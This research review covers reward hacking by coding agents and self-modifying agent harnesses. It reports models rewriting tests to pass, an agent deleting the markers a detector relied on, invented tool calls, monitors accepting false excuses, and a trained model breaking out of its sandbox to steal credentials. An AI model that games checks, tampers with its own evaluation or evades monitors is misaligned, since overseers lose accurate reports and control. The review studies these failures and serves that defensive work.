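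*ImpossibleBench* alters tests to contradict the written task, so a pass proves that the code violates the task, but not that the model meant to cheat. In one case, the task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, while the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct version. When the test failed, it reversed the priority and justified this as backward compatibility. It may have made up the excuse, or it may have trusted the test more than the task. A monitor based on a language model accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

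These rates are for tasks with no honest solution, so they are much higher than one would expect in ordinary work. But agents do encounter bad tests in practice, such as the overly strict ones in SWE-bench Pro, and an agent under pressure to pass has to guess the missing details or find another way to pass the tests.

### Instructions and access

Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on how often the models passed the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of them when the prompt asked only for a function that met the specification and forbade changes to the tests. With the strictest prompt, which told the models to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect their scores on the original puzzles.

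Instructions had much less effect on SWE-bench, where the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes 2025 experiments by METR in which prompting also worked poorly. With the original prompt, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. When METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%, and none of the prompts it tried brought the rate below 70%. A prompt instruction is therefore weak protection for a gate, even if it works well in one kind of task.

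Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for human review was more effective for some models. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a small drop in honest performance. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Most self-modification loops accept only working code, so they give the agent no credit for reporting a bad test.

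Feedback after failed submissions had the opposite effect. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, but also from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones.

Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero. The few remaining passes mostly seemed to come from code written to handle a wide range of possible tests. But hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks, since an honest agent uses tests to learn what the code should do. Read-only access kept most of the benefit of visible tests while preventing agents from editing them, and it helped most with models like Opus 4.1 that relied on such edits.

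### Rates for models released in 2026

*Reward Hacking*, an online extract from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. These were the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes this later model as less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Its executive summary gives no rate for test exploitation.

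Exploit rates can be far lower when an honest solution exists. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or reading the answer from nearby files. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts reduced exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success. However, models with near-zero rates on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often, so a low rate on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones.

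At the other extreme, Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted exploits in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Exploit rates depend heavily on the opportunities an environment offers, so a single rate for a model means little without its setting.

Some exploits produce correct code. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor audited runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the model's successful fixes were published ones it had retrieved from the project's history or the internet. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

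A retrieved fix is usually the developers' own, so it probably isn't an overfitting patch. Retrieving it is still reward hacking, because the score was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem. Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when the sources were closed off, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without them.

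Researchers disagree about whether more capable models exploit tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, except within the Claude family, and Cursor's audit found the same, except for GPT models. *SpecBench* reports the opposite. Much of this conflict comes from what Δ measures, since a weak model that fails to combine features adds to Δ but scores nothing on an impossible task.

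### When passing tests is the reward in training

A self-modifying agent that edits only its harness starts with the habits its model learned in training. Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If tests decide the reward, training can reinforce exploits just as it reinforces real solutions.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents across mixed tasks, reports that models in one early run recovered copies of the reference code that the developers had left in the environment. On one set of tasks, this exploit appeared in 12.33% of all attempts but 42.84% of the rewarded ones, so an attempt that used it was about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files.

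In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable rewards, then tested it on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Its rate of exploiting the tests rose from 3% to 38%. The researchers also gave the same training to versions that had first learned a written set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation. Those versions learned to exploit the tests too, even when the reward included credit for following the principles. On unrelated text tasks, they still gamed the grading less than the original model did. Monitors caught a smaller share of their exploits in code.

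Models that learn one kind of exploit can go on to use others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to override the program that checked their answers in a number puzzle. The same models then fitted their code to the visible tests when given ordinary programming problems. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits, and reinforcement learning raised the rate for every model.

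Learning to exploit tests may also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about several exploits, through its training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments where those exploits worked. According to Rogero's summary, learning to exploit the tasks sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

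The same study found a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model may still learn the exploit, but wider misbehaviour becomes less likely, perhaps because the model is following its instructions instead of breaking them. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works and that later research has found limitations.

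Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a less consistent effect in a replication with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four models learned to use the exploits under most training settings when the prompt described them, even though the prompt also asked the models not to use them. Two of the four learned to use them when their knowledge of the exploits came only from training documents.

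Wider misbehaviour appeared in some evaluations but not others. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that tested for this, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of trials in the other three evaluations reported separately. In two models, the documents about exploits increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from the documents rather than from rewards for using exploits.

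Anthropic studied the question again in August 2026 with a much larger model. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, by Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and others, describes an Opus-sized model trained on 80 production environments that the researchers knew were exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

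That last result differs from the 2025 study and suggests narrower generalisation: the model learned to pursue a high score by almost any means but did not become hostile in general. This is still a concern for self-modification, where there is always a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks, which makes reward hacking a plausible cause. But comparing a model before and after training cannot fully separate the effect of exploitable rewards from that of large amounts of reinforcement learning. The researchers would also need a second model, trained for the same amount in environments without the flaws.

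## Audits of what self-modifying agents changed in themselves

Some self-modifying systems store every version of the agent they produce, so researchers can read its edits as well as its scores.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own harness while its language model stays fixed. The search starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for shell commands and a tool that views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

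1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of children lowers it, but the chance is never zero.
2. The parent reads logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

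This acceptance gate is loose because an agent can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Scores matter mainly when the system picks parents and when the researchers pick the best agent at the end. A stricter gate might have done worse. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a rule requiring every agent to outscore its parent would have excluded both.

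After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all 225 Polyglot tasks, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If both agents did as well on the original 50 tasks as before, the best agent solved about 29% of the other 175 and the first about 14%, a gain of about 14 points, compared with 24 points on the tasks that had guided selection.

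The improvement also carried over between benchmarks, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Many of the edits were general, such as letting the agent view a file by line range or replace a single string instead of the whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and a model choose the best attempt, which raises the score partly by using more computation per task.

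### A perfect score from removing the markers

In a separate run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the same system to correct a fault in how agents called tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input was very long. In one log, the model reported that six Django tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect invented tool calls, the harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, and its score was the average of its points per task, from 0 to 2. It earned one point on a task if it invented no tool calls, and a second if it also used real tools throughout.

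Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit replaced the markers used by the detector with a different log format, although the instructions said not to change them. The detector then found nothing, whether or not the model still invented tool calls. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without replacing the markers. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the output if no tool had run. Deleting the invented text also hides it from the detector, but it fixes part of the real problem if the agent no longer reads the invented results.

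Selecting for the highest score would favor agent 114 over agent 96, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by inspecting what each agent had done. Agent 114's edit was tampering because it changed the code that recorded the test. A comment in its code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which is an ordinary reason to rewrite a log, so the edit alone does not show intent to cheat. The agents could see the code that wrote the markers but not the functions that checked for them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more common when the checking functions were visible, so hiding them helped but did not prevent it.

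### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to look for tampering in the published records of five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS, AFlow and ScientistOne. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new agents, and AFlow searches for workflows made of model calls. ScientistOne automates research and does not rewrite its own harness, but its agents can edit the workspace and settings they share.

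The fifth system, HyperAgents, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed procedure turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes edits into one program that can rewrite both. The scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in their main experiments. They report gains on held-out tasks in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The evolved editing part also helped produce better agents for grading Olympiad mathematics, a field new to it. They caution that these results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement.

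Wang, Zhang and Shao use "harness tampering" more broadly than this report uses "tampering". It covers any edit that breaks an obligation on which the self-improvement process depends. They classify each such edit in two ways:

- **Role:** the edit affects how the system runs an agent, evaluates it, selects it, records its results, or passes material to later iterations.
- **Obligation:** the edit violates valid measurement, accurate records, correct procedure, permitted access, intact protected files, correct attribution to sources, or completeness.

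In one example, two lines in a large and otherwise harmless change set the recorded accuracy to 1.0 before saving it. The labels give the role as recording and the broken obligation as keeping accurate records. They depend on the code before and after the change, not on intent or on whether the edit raised the score.

The table shows what the auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, found. The last column is a calculation explained below.

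| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agent | Benign edits per iteration that would produce this rate through false flags alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Ancestry not recorded | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5 |
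| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

### How far to trust the auditor

To measure the auditor's accuracy, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted edits in real harness changes from three of the systems. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the edits in pairs, one tampering and one benign, with the same location and apparent purpose. The auditor, Luna, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. As the auditor, Sol found 86.7% but wrongly flagged 9.3%, and it cost about thirty times as much to run.

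A false-positive rate of 6.3% per edit compounds over a whole iteration. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among ten benign edits is 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%. The last column of the table uses the same formula to find how many benign edits per iteration would produce each reported rate through false flags alone. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of 63.1% could come entirely from false flags if a typical iteration had about 15 separate benign edits. The proportion of correct flags also depends on how common tampering is. If one edit in twenty were tampering, only about 38% of Luna's flags would be correct.

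The true error rate on ordinary edits could be lower, because the planted benign edits sat in the same sensitive places as the tampering edits and may have been harder to judge than typical ones. It could also be higher, because the test counted false flags only on planted edits, not in the surrounding code. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some iterations without a finding may contain tampering.

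The findings also don't look like independent errors. If they were, an average of 1.12 per iteration would leave about 31% of ADAS iterations with no finding, but only about 15% had none. The same real fault may recur in most iterations, or Luna may tend to report about one problem in any change it examines. People would have to check a random sample of the findings to tell these explanations apart and estimate the true rate.

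The breakdown by type is even less certain, because Luna named the right role for only about 54% of the planted edits it found and the right obligation for about 61%. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents, and recording accounted for 30% of those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The official scoring in HyperAgents was fixed, so changes to evaluation code there may have affected only how the agent judged its own work.

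In the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, code from the first ten iterations that Luna flagged was still present in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations, so selection by score had not removed it. Real tampering would be expected to persist if it raised the score or did no visible harm, but so would harmless code that Luna had flagged by mistake.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. An audit reported a finding in 63.1% of the machine's iterations, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because the audit also counts faults such as incomplete records. The audit shows that self-modifying agents' edits deserve inspection, but its rates are too uncertain to show how often these agents tamper with their tests.

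### Opposite results on Terminal-Bench

Unlike reading the edits, testing the agent on new tasks can show how much of a gain is real. Two studies did this with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and got very different results.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 held out. They used the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, but turned off a component that looked for ready-made harnesses for the benchmark.

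In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had each model edit the harness it was running on. Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks drawn equally from five benchmarks, and Xu held out 29 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Model | Study | Held-out score before | Held-out score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 63.3% | 64.5% |
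| GPT-5.4 | Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Xu | 50.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Xu | 66.7% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Xu | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Xu | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran each of 34 tasks twice, so the changes they measured, 1.2 and 1.4 points, each amount to about one run out of 68. They found no significant gain, but a sample this small could miss a real gain of a few points.

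Xu's starting harness had obvious faults and plenty of room to improve. It was a single 49-line file with no limit on how long a command could run or how much text it could return, so one very long output could end a run. All four models added both limits within two rounds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain across the benchmarks came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. On Terminal-Bench, the starting harness also scored 11 points below Codex, the harness that engineers had built for the same model.

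Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that their setting left less room for improvement. The models already did well with just a shell tool, and the remaining failures may have come from the models. The studies also used different models, training tasks and search methods, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered most.

In experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, making repeated attempts with the original harness was simpler than evolving the harness and solved more tasks. When the agents could use the benchmark's tests while working, at least one of five separate attempts with the original harness passed on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for five versions of an evolving harness. Harness changes helped much more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could revise its harness during play. But each harness adapted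 to the game on which it was scored, so this is evidence that agents can adapt to one task, not that the changes would help on others.

### What held-out gains can hide

Across its five benchmarks, Xu's method raised held-out scores by about 5 points for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On five outside benchmarks, Sol's evolved harness scored an average of 12.5 points higher than the original. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90% once the harness shortened the long search results that had often ended the run. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

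Xu's system kept any new version that could run and met a few technical conditions, regardless of its score, and the average held-out score of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 9.2 points. Luna's first edit deleted old messages when the conversation grew long, sometimes including the user's request. Its runs then became longer because it had lost information it needed. Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition, and over the next three rounds it cut the history kept after each deletion from 480,000 to 48,000 characters. The first bad edit led to more bad edits, and comparing scores on new tasks could have stopped this.

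Held-out tasks can also share the patterns an agent exploited. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this by dividing each gain into three parts. They gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one to see how much of the gain extra computation could explain. They also disabled any shortcuts they found in the evolved harness and attributed the resulting drop to overfitting. The rest of the gain was an upper limit on general improvement.

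Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 had a significant gain on the tasks used in the search. In those, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The most extreme harnesses were for ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents follow text instructions. One grew from 66 to 503 lines and solved every search task without calling its language model. It listed 47 objects and where to look for them, and included fixed steps for heating, cooling and cleaning.

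That harness did no worse than the original on held-out ALFWorld tasks, because new tasks from the same benchmark followed the same patterns. *Harness-Delta Attribution* counts this as overfitting, although the harness would be good for someone who only wanted to solve ALFWorld. *Bad Genius* (2026) calls such patterns benchmark-wide shortcuts and proposes testing whether the gain remains when evaluators change the tasks so that the shortcuts no longer work.

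The division into three parts also depends on which shortcuts the reviewers find. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting in four of the five combinations with a significant gain, but in two of those four, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The apparent general improvement in those two cases may have been undetected overfitting or luck in selection.

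Results on other benchmarks or later tasks are stronger evidence than results on a held-out part of the same benchmark. *MemoHarness* (2026) tests evolved harnesses on six outside benchmarks and reports gains beyond the benchmark used in the search. The test plan in *VERSE* (2026) includes 107 tasks from a newer release than any used in its search, version selection or main test.

### Selection on hidden scores in AIDE²

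*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for machine-learning and programming research. In the inner loop, the research agent works on a set of tasks and sees only public scores. The system then uses private data to grade the solutions the agent submits. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the new version if its average private grade is higher.

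The private scores are hidden from the research agent being rewritten, so fitting a solution to the public scores doesn't help it. However, the agent that writes the changes sees the average grade of every version, so the outer loop can still overfit to the private data over many rewrites. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so none can improve its grade simply by using a larger budget, as a harness that makes extra attempts can.

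In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection. The table compares the starting agent, the best agent from the first half of the run, the final agent, and the production agent that people at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years. The ranges are one standard error, and higher is better.

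| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent at halfway | Final agent | Human-developed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

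The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the tasks used for selection. Its lead over the human-developed agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within noise, and the weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Most of the gains had appeared by the halfway point, and the final agent was clearly better than the halfway agent only on ALE-Bench.

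The rate of reward hacking also fell, from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at the halfway point and 32% at the end. The human-developed agent's rate was 39%. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking with GPU kernels, as in *SpecBench*. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in a full training run, crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

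These rates come from 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the number counted as hacking fell from 21 to 12. The final agent and the human-developed one differ by only three combinations. An agent could lower its rate by speeding up fewer kernels, and a kernel tuned for the wrong input size could meet the definition of hacking without any gaming.

The selection rule rewarded solutions that still worked on private data, which favours agents that rely less on the public score, but it never measured reward hacking directly. After one accepted edit, every coding prompt included a reminder that a hidden dataset would decide the score and that general solutions were better. This reminder might explain much of the drop, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test which edits caused it. Another edit penalised solutions whose scores were far from those of the other top candidates, to avoid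 lucky results. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed this penalty, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

The final agent also changed how the system scored one of its tasks. The private scoring program crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the agent patched it so that one failure no longer stopped the rest. The researchers present this as a repair, which seems fair. But the patch also shows that the agent's code could affect its own grade, and hiding scores gives little protection if an agent can change how the system calculates them. The patch may have contributed to the rise in the private grade, but it cannot explain the gains on outside benchmarks.

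Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. Three runs used the halfway agent in the outer loop and three used the human-developed agent, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the result was inconclusive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that even a clear win would not have shown that one agent proposes better edits to the same code, because the runs work on different versions after the first accepted edit. Tests of STOP, an earlier system, were more direct because each version of its improver was given the same initial programs. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

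## Controlled experiments on acceptance gates

The audits of self-modifying agents could not show how many accepted edits were real improvements, because nobody knew the true effect of each edit. In controlled experiments, researchers either plant edits whose effect they know or score every candidate on a large set of tasks that the gate never uses. They can then count how often each acceptance rule is wrong.

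### A bet on every task that differs

The usual rule keeps any candidate with a higher score. *PACE* replaces it with a test based on betting. The current version of the agent and the candidate attempt the same tasks. The gate skips tasks where both succeed or both fail, because these don't show which is better. On each remaining task, w = 1 if the candidate succeeds and w = 0 if the current version does.

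The gate starts with an imaginary stake of E = 1 and updates it after each of these tasks:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)).

Here λ is the share of the stake that the gate bets on the candidate. The gate accepts the candidate once E reaches 1/α. With the default settings of λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5, a loss halves it, and acceptance requires a stake of 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins, and one that loses three times needs thirteen. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

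A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most an even chance of winning each task on which the two differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so a bet does not increase the stake on average. Over many such candidates, the average final stake is therefore at most 1, even if the gate stops each test as soon as the stake reaches 20. If more than 5% of the candidates reached 20, those alone would push the average above 1. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and it lets the gate check the stake after every task and stop early without raising its error rate. An ordinary significance test has to fix the number of tasks in advance.

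The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates may yield up to 10 false acceptances on average. The actual number can be much lower when the test set is small. If the two versions differ on only eight tasks, a candidate has to win all eight to be accepted. A useless candidate has a 1 in 256 chance of doing so, and 200 of them would produce fewer than one false acceptance on average. Limiting errors over a whole run requires a shared error budget, which this gate does not have.

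*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that two common practices invalidate even the limit for a single candidate. One is to pick the best of several candidates and then test it on the tasks used to pick it. With four useless candidates, the chance that the best one passes can be as high as 20%. The other is to reuse the same tasks in every round. *PACE* does this in its own experiments, so its error rate in later rounds has to be measured.

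### Results with a planted improvement

The agents in *PACE* were small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, working mostly on grade-school math problems. In each round, another model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The gate used 40 problems to decide whether to accept each edit, and *PACE* audited every accepted edit on a separate set of 120. An edit counted as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise, and as harmful if accuracy fell.

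In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction, so one possible edit, removing it, was known to be a large improvement. The table gives averages over five runs. "Either paired test" means the betting test or an ordinary significance test on the same 40 problems. The two tests gave the same results.

| Model size | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
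|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Usual rule | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | Either paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion | Usual rule | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | Either paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is uncertain because the gain under the usual rule had a standard deviation of 30 points across the five runs. The paired tests mainly prevented the occasional very bad run. The betting test also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

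The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the models' answers varied between attempts. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit labelled 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none despite its useless edits. The betting test accepted at most one edit per model across its three runs.

These conditions are easy for a cautious gate, because the good edit was either very large or absent. When a milder planted fault reduced the available gain to about 18 points, the betting test gained 14. The usual rule gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful. The audit also used only 120 problems, so an edit that truly adds one point will often appear to add nothing and be counted as false. All the edits were to prompts, and each result comes from three to five runs with a single family of models.

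### When caution costs more than it saves

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a paired gate on four larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-flash and GLM-5.2, which edited a lasting document of working instructions. The gate accepts a candidate only if its wins outweigh its losses, with each loss counting at least as much as a win; the result is statistically significant; and the candidate breaks only a limited share of the tasks that the current version solves. If wins and losses count equally, five wins and three losses fail the significance test, because a useless edit would do at least that well 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses pass, since a useless edit would manage that only 0.4% of the time.

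With the gate, final scores across five benchmarks and four models were on average 8.7 points higher than under the usual rule, and they were higher in all 20 combinations. On one benchmark of office documents, accepted edits for DeepSeek-V4-flash broke 42.8% of solved tasks under the usual rule and 0% with the gate. Part of that drop is by design, because the gate rejects edits that break solved tasks, so the final scores are better evidence. A version without the significance test gained 6.2 of the 8.7 points, which suggests that comparing results task by task mattered more than the test. The results tables have no error bars.

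Hu and Tang got a less favourable result after fixing their hypotheses in advance. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages to a bank into 77 types (Banking77) and solving the same kind of mathematics problems as before (GSM8K). The researchers measured the true gain on 600 held-out items. The table compares the usual rule with McNemar's exact test, the standard significance test for paired results, for gates that used 16, 64 or 256 items. Figures are averages over eight runs, in percentage points, with a standard error of up to 4.1.

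| Task and model size | Usual rule, 16 items | McNemar, 16 | Usual rule, 64 | McNemar, 64 | Usual rule, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

On TREC, the first rewrites usually helped, but the significance test missed much of the gain because it accepted so few edits. With 16 items, it accepted three in 16 runs. Two other rules did no better than the usual rule over whole runs. One of them chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. On Banking77, there was little to gain, and rejecting every edit was about as good as any other policy. The decline that *PACE* found under the usual rule did not recur in these runs.

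A good edit is hard to detect with any strict test when the test set is small. Suppose an edit fixes 15% of tasks and breaks 5%, a true gain of 10 percentage points. On 16 tasks, it will average 2.4 wins (tasks fixed) and 0.8 losses (tasks broken), far short of the eight straight wins that the betting test needs. On 128 tasks, it will average about 19 wins and 6 losses, which is just enough.

The betting test did help when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, decisions under the usual rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while those under the betting test raised it by 0.02. With 128 items, the usual rule did slightly better, raising accuracy by 0.50 points against 0.43 for the betting test. Hu and Tang suggest that better single decisions did not produce better runs because a version that wins partly by luck has an inflated score on the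 reused items. Later candidates have to beat that score, which makes the usual rule more cautious as the run goes on. The data fit this explanation, but no experiment isolated the effect.

The inflated scores are themselves a problem because developers see them. The final version's score on the reused items was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 items that the loop never uses removes this bias on average, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. The study covers only instructions for short tasks, and agents that edit code may produce good and bad candidates in different proportions.

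### A real gain can still hide a loss

A gate can reliably show that an edit raised the score without showing that the edit left everything else intact. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) consider agents that handle several categories of task, and gates that also require each category's score not to fall more than a tolerance η below some reference level. Many gates use the current version as the reference, which lets small losses add up. Suppose η is 5 points and each edit takes 5 points from one category and adds 7 to the only other category, raising the average by 1 point. Every edit passes the check, but after 14 edits the average has risen by 14 points and the first category has fallen by 70.

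Comparing each category with the starting version prevents this. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, no category can fall more than η + 2ε below its starting level, however many edits the gate accepts, because the rule allows a drop of η between the starting and current estimates, and each estimate can be off by ε. A stricter variant compares each category with its best level so far. In experiments where a language model edited prompts for reasoning puzzles, at least one category fell too far in 13 of 30 runs without a fixed reference, and in none of 30 with one. In all 13 runs, the loss was no longer visible in the final prompt, so a check at the end would have missed a fault that users had already encountered. A gate with a fixed reference also rejects more edits, and it protects only the categories that are measured.

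### Safeguards that cover for each other

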